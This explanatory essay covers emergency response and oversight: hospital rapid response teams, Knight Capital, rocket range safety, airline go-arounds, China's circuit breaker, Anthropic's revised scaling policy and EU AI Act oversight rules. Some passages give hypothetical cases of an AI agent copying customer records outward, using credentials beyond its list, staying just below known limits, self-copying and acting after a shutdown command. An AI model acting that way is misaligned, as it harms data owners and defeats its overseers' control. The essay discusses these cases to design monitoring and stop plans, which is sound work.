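In the Brazilian study, 61.8% of patients with a late call died within 30 days, compared with 41.9% of the others. Late calls still predicted death after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the patients. In the Portuguese hospital, 54.0% of patients with a late call died in hospital, compared with 50.5% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.622). Barbosa and colleagues nonetheless conclude that mortality was higher after late calls, but their data do not establish this.

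The Portuguese study included only 63 late calls, too few to rule out harm from delay. Its results are compatible with a death rate anywhere from about 10 percentage points lower after a late call to about 17 points higher. Larger studies mostly find that delay is associated with more deaths. *Delayed emergency team calls and associated hospital mortality* used data from 23 Australian hospitals and found that, after adjustment, the odds of death were 1.79 times as high when calls were more than 15 minutes late.

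None of this proves that the delay killed people, because staff may hesitate to call an emergency team for someone who is already dying. In the Portuguese hospital, doctors had already decided to limit treatment for 14.3% of the patients with late calls and 9.9% of the others, though this difference could be due to chance. Sundararajan, Flabouris and Thompson (2016), in *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems*, note that nobody yet knows how much of the extra mortality comes from such decisions. It would still be surprising if hours of delay made no difference to patients who could have recovered.

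### The MERIT trial

*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (Hillman, Chen, Cretikos and colleagues, 2005) reports the MERIT trial, which tested whether rapid response systems help patients by introducing them in randomly chosen hospitals. Of 23 Australian hospitals, 12 introduced an emergency team and 11 continued as before with their cardiac arrest teams. The researchers collected data for two months, spent four months training staff in the hospitals that were getting a team, and then compared the two groups for six months.

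The main outcome was the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care. The MERIT study investigators reported these rates per 1,000 admissions:

| | Hospitals without the new team | Hospitals with it | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to an emergency team | 3.1 | 8.7 | 0.0001 |
| Combined outcome | 5.86 | 5.31 | 0.640 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 | 0.736 |
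| Unplanned intensive care | 4.68 | 4.19 | 0.599 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 | 0.752 |

Staff in the hospitals with the new team called for help nearly three times as often, but the trial found no significant effect on any of the outcomes.

The result may mean that the system doesn't work, or that staff barely used it. In the hospitals with a team, staff called it for only 30% of the patients who met the calling criteria and later went to intensive care. Shearer and colleagues add that in 30% of the cardiac arrests at these hospitals, the patient had met the criteria and nobody had called, compared with 44% at the other hospitals.

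Suppose a team reaches 30% of the patients who are heading for one of the three outcomes and prevents the outcome in a third of those it reaches. Such a team is very effective, but the overall rate falls by only 10%. The actual rate was 9% lower in the hospitals with a team, and the trial was much too small to distinguish a difference of that size from chance.

However, the 30% figure probably understates how often staff used the team. It covers only patients who went to intensive care, so it leaves out patients the team treated successfully on the ward. The team may also have sent some patients to intensive care because it would help them, and the trial would have counted each as a bad outcome.

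According to *Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls*, the investigators listed several possible explanations, including that the team was ineffective, that hospitals had introduced it badly or too quickly, and that the trial was too small. The comparison hospitals may also have already been using much the same system, because their cardiac arrest teams often came to patients whose hearts had not stopped. This might help explain why cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell significantly across the two groups combined.

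Later analyses of the same data offer some evidence that the system helps if people use it. *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events* (2009) pooled all 23 hospitals, and Shearer and colleagues report that more frequent calls were associated with fewer bad outcomes. But the trial did not randomise how often staff called, so hospitals that called more often may have been better in other ways.

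*Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* (Chen, Flabouris and colleagues, 2009) found that among hospitals with the new team, those that started with the highest rates of bad outcomes improved the most. In one of them, the combined rate fell from 15.4 to 5.9 per 1,000 admissions. Some of this improvement would be expected without the team, since a hospital that has two unusually bad months will tend to do better afterwards. The comparison hospitals showed the same pattern for cardiac arrests, but not for unplanned admissions to intensive care.

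MERIT is therefore weak evidence about whether an emergency team helps the patients it reaches. It is better evidence that many people still don't call a response team after an organisation has written down triggers, trained them for four months and put the team on call. This can improve with time, since Difonzo cites a hospital where late calls fell from 40.3% to 22% in the five years after the system began. He also cites more recent reviews that combined many studies and found fewer cardiac arrests and deaths with rapid response systems, though earlier reviews had found the evidence inconclusive.

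### The time-budget condition

A response prevents the harm only if

detection time + decision time + action time < time to harm

where the time to harm, or time budget, starts at the first detectable sign. Detection time ends when somebody notices the sign, and decision time ends when somebody with the authority to act decides to do so. Action time runs until the action takes effect. A team that has arrived but not yet treated the patient is still using up the time budget.

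The condition shows which delay is worth reducing. The Portuguese wards usually measured vital signs every six hours. If a patient's first sign appears just after a check, seven hours before a cardiac arrest, nobody may notice it for six hours. The team then needs up to 15 minutes to arrive, which leaves 45 minutes for the staff to decide and for the treatment to work. More frequent checks would help this patient a great deal.

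In other cases, faster detection alone does not help. In a hypothetical example, an AI agent starts copying customer records to an outside computer and will finish in 20 minutes. The watcher notices after four minutes, then spends 18 minutes finding a manager who can approve a shutdown. Cutting off the agent's access takes three more. Even if the watcher had noticed immediately, approval and cutoff would have taken 21 minutes, and the copying would already have finished.

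| | Detection | Decision | Action | Total | Stopped within 20 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original arrangement | 4 min | 18 min | 3 min | 25 min | No |
| Instant detection | 0 min | 18 min | 3 min | 21 min | No |
| Watcher may act alone | 4 min | 2 min | 3 min | 9 min | Yes |

Even a perfect detector would not save any records, because deciding and acting together take longer than the copying. Letting the watcher act alone would stop the agent with 11 minutes to spare, but would probably also cause more mistaken shutdowns.

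If harm builds up gradually and the response comes before the harm is complete, cutting a minute from any stage reduces the total. If copying the same records took an hour at a steady rate, the original arrangement would protect more than half of them, and instant detection would protect a few more.

Average decision times can be misleading. A decision that usually takes two minutes but an hour when the manager is asleep will fail at night, even if the average is good. An organisation that wants to use the condition has to measure its slow cases, including those in which nobody made a decision.

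### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a software error cost the US stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million and took about 45 minutes to stop. The company had received warnings before the market opened, and one of its attempts to fix the problem made it worse. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight agreed to in a settlement, without admitting or denying most of the findings.

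Knight had installed new code in the system that sent its orders to stock exchanges. The system ran on eight servers, but a technician forgot to copy the code to one of them, and nobody checked. On that server, the new type of customer order accidentally switched on an old program called Power Peg. Power Peg used to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but Knight had moved that function years earlier without retesting the program, so it kept sending orders.

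Between about 8:01 a.m. and the start of trading at 9:30, a Knight computer sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the order system and the error "Power Peg disabled". This gave the company almost an hour and a half to find the mistake, but nobody acted on the emails. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Nobody had the job of reading the emails or a rule for what to do about them. The emails look like an obvious warning in hindsight, but the SEC's order does not mention how many other automated emails the same people received, and an unfamiliar error message about a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003 may not have looked urgent.

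When the market opened, senior staff quickly noticed that shares were building up in one of the firm's accounts. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's $2 million limit, so staff had to know it already. The screen raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the trades were coming from.

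Knight had no procedures for an incident like this. Its technology staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This activated Power Peg on those servers, so they also began sending uncontrolled orders. By the time Knight stopped the system, it had turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades.

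Knight's staff tried to repair the system before containing the damage. The firm lost an average of roughly $10 million a minute, so even a correct diagnosis would have been expensive if it took long. Disconnecting the system would have stopped the orders without anyone having to understand the fault. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

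Disconnecting a system can also do harm. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, and the failing system normally handled at least 1%, so a needless shutdown would have affected many customers. But the account's limit was $2 million, and Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth several billion. Knight could have set an automatic stop far above the limit and still prevented most of the loss. It already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but had none for this system.

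## How a pre-committed response plan works and fails

A written rule might have led Knight Capital's staff to disconnect their system before looking for the fault. But such a rule helps only if its trigger is well chosen and people follow it. Rocket launch teams, airlines and stock markets have all used such rules, with very different results.

### The parts of a plan

A complete plan specifies the trigger, the action, who has the authority to take it, the deadline, a default if nobody answers, and the conditions for restarting. The last two are easy to forget. Without a default, the system keeps running when nobody answers the phone, and if the plan doesn't set restart conditions, the argument it was meant to prevent starts as soon as the system is off.

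Suppose a company's AI agent writes software and has a list of the machines, accounts and passwords it may use. This sample plan covers what happens if the agent uses one that isn't on the list.

| Part | What the plan says |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The log shows the agent using, or trying to use, a machine, account or password that is not on its list. The agent's apparent reason does not matter. |
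| First action | The watcher presses a control that cuts the agent's network access and freezes it, along with any other agents it has started. The watcher does not delete anything. |
| Authority | The watcher on duty decides alone. |
| Deadline | The watcher freezes the agent within 60 seconds of the entry appearing on the screen. |
| If the freeze fails | The watcher phones the data centre, which switches off the agent's machines within five minutes. |
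| Second action | The watcher phones the on-call security engineer, who replaces any exposed password within 15 minutes and checks whether other agents have used it. |
| Default | If software flags the entry and the watcher does nothing for 60 seconds, the software freezes the agent. If the engineer does not answer within five minutes, the watcher phones a named deputy. The agent stays frozen in the meantime. |
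| Restart | The engineer and the agent's owner both confirm in writing that they know how the agent got the access, have closed that route and have reviewed everything the agent did with it. If the list was simply out of date, they correct it first. |
| Afterwards | The company records every use of the plan, including false alarms, and does not penalise a watcher for a mistaken freeze. |

Under the plan, one person can freeze the agent in a second, but two people have to agree before it runs again. Freezing preserves the evidence, and a mistaken freeze does fairly little harm, since the agent can usually carry on from where it was.

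The sample plan has gaps. The automatic freeze works only for entries that the software recognises. An agent frozen halfway through moving a database might leave it unusable, so the owner of such an agent would have to agree on a safer action beforehand. An agent that does damage using only its permitted access never sets off this trigger.

### Why decide in advance

A plan spares the watcher from inventing a response under pressure. The watcher only has to decide whether the trigger has occurred.

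Deciding early should also reduce bargaining. During an incident, the person whose project is about to stop can usually think of a reason why this case is different. When the company writes the plan, nobody knows whose project it will interrupt, so people can agree more easily on a strict limit.

Without a pre-committed plan, a watcher who stops an agent may have to justify the lost work, and can rarely prove that something bad would have happened otherwise. With a plan, the watcher only has to show that the plan's trigger occurred, and anyone who wants to restart the agent has to justify restarting it.

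The drawback of committing in advance is that people know less when they write the plan than they will during the incident. If a rule spares the watcher from having to argue for a response, it also keeps the watcher from changing that response when there is a good argument for doing so.

### Evidence from if-then planning

Psychologists have tested a personal version of the idea, called an implementation intention, in which a person decides in advance when to act on a goal. Someone who wants to exercise more might plan, "if it is Monday and I have finished work, then I will go for a run". In theory, people then notice the chosen situation more readily and act with little further thought.

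Gollwitzer and Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis combined 94 tests and found an average effect of d = 0.65, meaning that people with a plan did better than people without one by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. This d is different from the d′ of signal detection. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of people without one.

Later results are more mixed. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2024) combined 642 tests and found average effect sizes between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Plans worked better if they had an explicit if-then form, if people rehearsed them, and if people strongly wanted to reach the goal.

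Some large field experiments found smaller effects. Milkman and colleagues (2011) tested reminders about free flu vaccinations at a company. Of the employees sent an ordinary reminder, 33.1% got vaccinated. A reminder with a space to write down a date and time raised the rate by 4.2 percentage points, but a space for the date alone made no significant difference. Carrera and colleagues (2018) asked gym members to plan their visits, but the members did not exercise more often.

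Someone who plans to go for a run is following their own plan and wants to do it, but a watcher in an organisation's emergency follows a plan that somebody else wrote, perhaps years after reading it. Following it also burdens colleagues who may object. The hospital staff described in the previous section often knew that their patient met the calling criteria and still didn't call.

Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer (2015) had small groups decide how much more to invest in a failing project. Groups often put more money into such a project to try to recover what they have already spent. In the study, groups were less likely to do this if they had made an if-then plan to view the project as a neutral observer would. But the participants had no careers or real money at stake.

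This research is good evidence for writing triggers in an explicit if-then form and rehearsing them. It provides much less evidence about whether people will carry out a plan when their colleagues or managers would prefer that they ignore it.

### Rocket range safety

A rocket that veers off course can hit a town within minutes. Large US rockets therefore carry a flight termination system, which destroys the rocket or shuts down its engines. At the traditional launch ranges, a safety officer watches the flight and can trigger the system.

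Before launch, analysts calculate where debris could fall and draw limits on a map to protect populated areas. During flight, computers keep estimating where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped at that moment. If this point crosses a limit, the officer destroys the rocket. The written criteria also cover a rocket that is clearly out of control and one that could reach people after the officer has lost track of it.

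The officer works for the range, not for the company or agency that wants the rocket to reach orbit. The officer doesn't have to ask the customer whether the satellite is worth the risk, because the customer accepted the criteria before the launch and knows that the officer will apply them.

Following strict rules sometimes means losing a good rocket. On the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron in New Zealand in May 2017, safety officials lost reliable position data about four minutes after launch and ended the flight, as their procedures required. Rocket Lab later found that a contractor had misconfigured the ground equipment and that the rocket had been flying normally. The officials were still right to follow the rule, because they could not tell where the rocket was going.

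Launch operators have increasingly moved the decision to end a flight to a computer on the rocket. The computer calculates the rocket's position from satellite navigation and motion sensors, and automatically ends the flight if the rocket breaks limits that people loaded beforehand. SpaceX first relied on such a system as its main safety system in February 2017.

Much of the reason was cost. Ranges no longer need as many radars, radio transmitters and staff for each launch, and can prepare for the next one sooner. The computer also needs no radio link to the ground, reacts faster than a person, and can handle several boosters returning at once.

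People still make the difficult decisions, but they make all of them before launch. This is probably the purest form of a pre-committed plan, and it has no watcher in the final step.

A response plan can fail even when the decision is fast if the action takes too long to work. During the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship in April 2023, the onboard system fired its explosives after the rocket lost control, but the rocket did not break up until about 40 seconds later. SpaceX had to improve the system before flying again.

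Harm is easier to predict in range safety than in supervising an AI agent. Physics gives a good estimate of where a falling rocket will land, and a map shows who lives there. No single number shows how close an AI agent is to causing harm. Access lists and spending limits come closest, but they cover only some of the ways an agent can do damage.

### Airline go-arounds

Airline pilots have a similarly strict rule but usually ignore it. An approach is unstable if the aircraft is below a set height, often 1,000 feet, and is still too fast, off its path, descending too steeply or not ready to land. Most airlines then require a go-around, in which the pilots climb away and try again.

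*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), written for the Flight Safety Foundation, reports that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews continue to land in 95% to 97% of them. The usual summary is that pilots follow the rule to go around about 3% of the time.

This figure seems roughly right, but it is old and depends somewhat on how an unstable approach is defined. It comes mostly from reviews published around 2011, although airlines that privately tracked their own compliance reported similar rates of 3% to 5%. Most policies require a go-around if a single measurement is out of limits, while one official US definition counts an approach as unstable only if more than two are. A couple of airlines said their pilots comply nearly 100% of the time. If so, airlines can get pilots to follow the rule, but nobody has published the data to check.

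The report's best-known claim, that go-arounds could prevent 54% of all accidents, is less well supported. Its summary says that a go-around could have avoided 83% of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway. It then applies that 83% to all approach and landing accidents, which are 65% of accidents, to get 54%. But runway excursions are only 33% of accidents, and 83% of that is about 27%. Elsewhere, the report says that more than 80% of all approach and landing accidents were preventable, which would justify the 54% figure. Either way, just over half of landing excursions followed a stable approach, so a rule about unstable approaches would not have called for an early go-around in those cases.

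The researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots to find out why they continue unstable approaches. About half had experienced both a go-around and an unstable landing in the past five years. The researchers randomly assigned each of these pilots to recall either their latest go-around or their latest unstable landing. Ratings in the table run from 1 to 6.

| | Recalled a go-around | Recalled an unstable landing |
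|---|---|---|
| Saw the situation as risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Agreed with the company's policy | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| Felt afterwards that the decision was right | 5.74 | 3.51 |
| Had wind shear (a sudden change in wind) | 20% | 13% |
| Had a contaminated runway | 12% | 6% |

Most of the pilots who landed had thought they could manage. Blajev and Curtis also say that pilots find the criteria unrealistic. In a separate test, pilots said that an aircraft should be on its path by about 800 feet, but that they could correct its speed and rate of descent as late as 500 feet.

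The weather probably explains some of why pilots went around in one case and not in another. They were more likely to go around when conditions were worse, which suggests that they replaced the airline's trigger with their own estimate of the danger. Disagreement with the policy doesn't explain the difference, since pilots who went around and pilots who didn't agreed with it about equally. Company pressure doesn't explain it either, because both groups said it had hardly influenced them.

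The random assignment determined which event a pilot recalled, not what the pilot did at the time. Someone who landed safely may remember the approach as less risky than it felt. But many pilots who landed regretted it, which is harder to dismiss as an excuse.

Of the pilots who recalled a go-around, 56% remembered someone urging the crew to make one, compared with 13% of the others. A rule that requires the second pilot to speak up may therefore work better than one that relies on the pilot flying to notice and decide.

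Managers did little to enforce the policy. In a second survey, of 128 managers, more than a third said they did not debrief every crew that broke the rule. Only about a quarter estimated compliance across the industry, and their average guess was 20%. Those who estimated compliance at their own airline guessed 34% on average. Few managers answered the survey, and the researchers suspect that those who did cared more about the subject than most.

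Full compliance also carries risk. About 40,000 of every million approaches are unstable, and at 3% compliance these lead to 1,200 go-arounds. Crews report that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits. If every crew complied, these outcomes would rise from about 120 to 4,000, unless pilots also got better at go-arounds. Most would not be accidents, but an airline should still want a trigger that rarely fires when landing would be safe.

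Blajev and Curtis recommend automatic alerts, compliance targets, and a follow-up without punishment after every unstable landing. They also suggest letting crews agree on limited exceptions before they descend, based on the day's conditions. For example, a crew might allow itself ten seconds to touch down instead of seven on a long, dry runway, but not on a short, wet one.

A company could easily do the same follow-up for the people who watch its AI agents, by counting how often each trigger occurred and how often the watcher acted. If watchers ignored a trigger nine times out of ten, the company would have to enforce the rule or change it before an incident showed that watchers rarely followed it.

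### China's stock-market circuit breaker

Even when everyone follows a plan exactly, a badly chosen trigger can make an emergency worse. China introduced a circuit breaker for its stock markets at the start of 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies rose or fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if the change reached 7%. The pause was supposed to give investors time to calm down.

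On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell by 5%. Trading stopped and resumed, and within minutes the fall reached 7% and the market closed. The same thing happened on 7 January, less than half an hour after the market opened. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

The two limits were too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would lock investors in until the next day, so anyone who feared this had a reason to sell immediately. The regulator acknowledged this "magnet effect". A 5% limit was also low for a market that had moved that much on many days in 2015.

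The United States uses wider limits of 7%, 13% and 20%. In March 2020, falls in American share prices triggered the 7% halt on four days but never reached 13% before the close. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the limits, because the markets and their investors also differ. Chinese shares also fell by about 6% on 26 January, when the circuit breaker was no longer in force, so the rule did not cause all of the selling.

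Still, the case shows that a trigger can change the behaviour it measures. Engineers who know that a certain limit triggers a freeze might rush their work through before reaching it. An AI agent that can read its own limits might stay just below them, whether or not its actions are safe. Keeping triggers secret would reduce this problem but make it harder for people to prepare for them.

### AI developers' promises to pause

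China's regulator could withdraw its own rule overnight, and AI developers have the same power over their advance commitments, which they call frontier safety frameworks. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

These commitments are mostly triggered by what a model can do rather than what it has done. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Under the original policy, reaching a threshold required stronger safeguards. Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if those safeguards were not ready, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI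 development*.

Determining whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold is much harder than determining whether a rocket has crossed a line on an officer's map. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, defines its threshold for automated AI research as the ability to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Anthropic decides whether a model has reached it. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the company has assessed the risk adequately. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its mission.

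Anthropic removed the general pledge to pause from the February version, citing a collective-action problem. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive made the same point, saying unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

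Another reason was that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund explain that such a declaration would have obliged the company to add very costly safeguards or even to pause. A watcher who loses a week's work with every alarm would have a similar incentive not to raise one.

Some conditions for delay remain:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
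- If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Both conditions depend on facts about other companies that Anthropic acknowledges it often won't know. Neither requires a delay in the most worrying case, a close race against careless competitors. The company has also promised to keep its existing safeguards and to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, with its reasons for going ahead. The 2 April revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

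Critics objected to the change itself and to how Anthropic had presented the old pledge. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the change as a question of trust, because the company abandoned many earlier commitments. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay defending the change, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Another objection was that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

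Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, replied that he had always expected such policies to influence the world mainly by leading to regulation, and that his earlier writing had discussed escape clauses. His essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also describes an original aim that did not require an unbreakable promise, which was for a public standard to make a company work hard on safeguards because falling short would be embarrassing.

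The old policy had an escape clause, which at first applied only in an extreme emergency. A later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a comparable provision. Williams and Freund therefore think that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway, and that it is better to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise the company would not keep.

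They also point out that breaking the old pledge would have attracted public scrutiny, and that a real pause would have shown outsiders that the company took the danger seriously. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable but explains why it is going ahead would probably have less effect. Other companies might also weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

The critics are right that a plan is pre-committed only if the party it constrains cannot change the limits as it approaches them, just as the rocket's owner cannot move the safety limits during the flight. Anthropic was able to rewrite its limits before reaching them, and did. The collective-action argument may be a good reason to make a commitment conditional, but Anthropic could have made that argument in 2023 and stated the condition prominently instead of in a footnote.

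We also do not know whether the old pledge would have worked, because by Anthropic's account the situation it was changing the policy to address had not arisen. The training pauses of summer 2026 do not settle this, because they followed incidents rather than the crossing of a capability threshold.

### Plans for losing control of an AI system

A pause is meant to prevent a disaster, but since 2025 several researchers have also proposed plans for what to do if an AI system is already operating outside human control. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) argue that comprehensive emergency protocols could reduce the harm.

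Gruetzemacher (2026) finds very little earlier work on what to do after control is lost. His framework covers response, which means containing the system and neutralising the threat, and resilience, which means preparing infrastructure and institutions to withstand the damage.

The plan in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) combines emergency response with precautions, including rules on where organisations may deploy AI, tests before deployment, and monitoring afterwards. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes building on China's existing emergency system, which has combined written plans with responsible organisations, procedures and laws since the early 2000s. That might save time, because officials would already know whom to call.

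The trigger is a weak point in these plans because experts do not agree on what loss of control means. *The Loss of Control Playbook* compares two definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* requires that a system operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control".

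Neither definition makes a good trigger as it stands. Almost any AI model sometimes fails to follow directions, so a plan based on the first definition could activate constantly. A plan based on the second would start only when there was no longer a clear way to stop the system. An emergency plan needs an earlier and more specific sign, such as an agent copying itself to an outside machine or continuing to act after a shutdown command.

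In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) use "indications and warning", a method from intelligence work in which analysts look for signs of a threat before it arrives. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with them, suggests that people could lose control gradually and then suddenly. If so, a plan probably needs several triggers tied to increasingly drastic actions, so that a small early sign can lead to a response that causes little disruption.

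Governments can also make the opposite mistake and act too readily. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, an October 2026 article from the Cato Institute, argues that US governors should need objective, verifiable findings before they invoke emergency powers over AI. A warning from inside an AI company would not be enough without independent scrutiny. The article also calls for limits on the scope and duration of these powers, and notes that Pennsylvania capped emergency declarations at 21 days only after its experience with COVID-19.

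Requiring independent verification is sensible for powers such as seizing property or suspending laws, but it could use up all the time available to freeze an AI agent. A plan could allow a brief, reversible action at the first sign of trouble and require stronger evidence for anything that lasts longer.

Exercises have tested little of this so far. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency brought together more than 50 experts for four hours to simulate a security incident involving an AI system, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. They practised sharing information and coordinating between companies and government. The exercise came before the loss-of-control plans and dealt with cybersecurity more generally.

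Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, relaying an Axios report from October 2026, describes Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies working through scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts banking, power or telecommunications. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios. Some of the planning reportedly concerns how to educate Congress after a major incident, which is important but would not contain the incident itself.

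Talking through a response plan can reveal that two managers each expect the other to give the shutdown order, but it cannot show whether the shutdown control works or how long it takes. Confined-space rescuers have to practise the rescue itself. An AI company could similarly have a watcher freeze a working agent without warning, time each step, and then try to restart the agent under the conditions set in the plan.

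## Who may stop the system, and who is answerable

A drill can show that a stop control works, but a watcher who expects to be punished for a mistaken stop may still hesitate to use it in a real emergency. To act on the problems they see, watchers need permission to stop the system, a working control, and an employer that won't punish an honest mistake.

### Authority, means and protection from blame

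The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) checks how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, says that overseers also need intentions that fit the role and enough information to judge the system's decisions.

The paper gives examples of what happens when a condition is missing. In 2020 the British exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual used the algorithm.

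Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had the authority to override software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. But they had little information about the software and inadequate training, so they hesitated or struggled to override it. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to override the result. However, they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

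Incentives can keep people from overriding a system even when they are allowed to. Staff of Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, could reject a notice, but they had targets for the number of notices, and many approved them without a proper review. The EDPS also describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who tended to put their company's interests first and were no more likely to follow an AI system's fair recommendations than its unfair ones.

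Protection from blame also affects what a watcher reports. If a watcher is reprimanded for mistaken stops while missed problems usually go unnoticed, the watcher has good reason to require stronger evidence before acting. An employer can counter this by reviewing missed stops as carefully as mistaken ones.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems most heavily. These are mainly systems for uses the Act lists, such as education or the administration of justice, and AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Act divides duties between the provider, who develops or sells the system, and the deployer, who uses it.

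Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the text of the law as of 27 July 2026, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly,
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output (automation bias),
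- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output, and
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The safe state matters because an abrupt stop can itself do damage.

The requirement about over-reliance is the weakest of these, because someone can know about automation bias and still be prone to it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the requirement is hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the deployer, not the provider, decides how many cases an overseer must get through in an hour.

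The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. "Support" could include protection from blame, but neither article mentions reprisals.

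None of these duties applies yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the listed uses and the later one to regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

Many AI agents may fall outside these rules even then. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that agents are not necessarily high-risk, and they consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems meant to run largely on their own. A company whose agent only writes ordinary business software would probably have no duty under Article 26 to assign anyone to watch it.

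### What the articles leave open

A deployer could comply with the wording of Article 26 by giving a trained employee the power to stop the system, even if that employee also had several other jobs and an eight-hour watch. The article leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. By contrast, the US rule on confined spaces bars the attendant from duties that might interfere with watching.

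Official guidance fills some of the gaps. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), published a non-binding guide to Article 14. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) helps EU institutions assess their own arrangements, but it is not a test of legal compliance.

| | Articles 14 and 26 | AESIA's guide | EDPS checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a watch | No limit | No limit | No time limit, but a maximum workload per shift and rest after demanding decisions |
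| Watching as the only duty | Not required | Not required | No other tasks during oversight |
| Number of overseers | Two must confirm a remote biometric identification, with exceptions | Repeats the Act | More than one for decisions with serious effects on people |
| Tests of detection | Not required | Deliberate errors in a test environment | Regular planted anomalies, with accuracy and speed recorded |
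| Actions decided in advance | Suspend use if the system may present a risk | Procedures for oversight and a way to switch the system off immediately | Written escalation procedures |
| Protection from blame | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Power to halt the system without reprisal |

The EDPS checklist comes close to describing a dedicated watcher. But a maximum workload is better suited to someone who reviews separate cases than to someone who follows a continuous log, whose attention can decline even when little happens. Escalation procedures also fall short of a full response plan, because they may specify whom to call but not what to do if that person doesn't answer.

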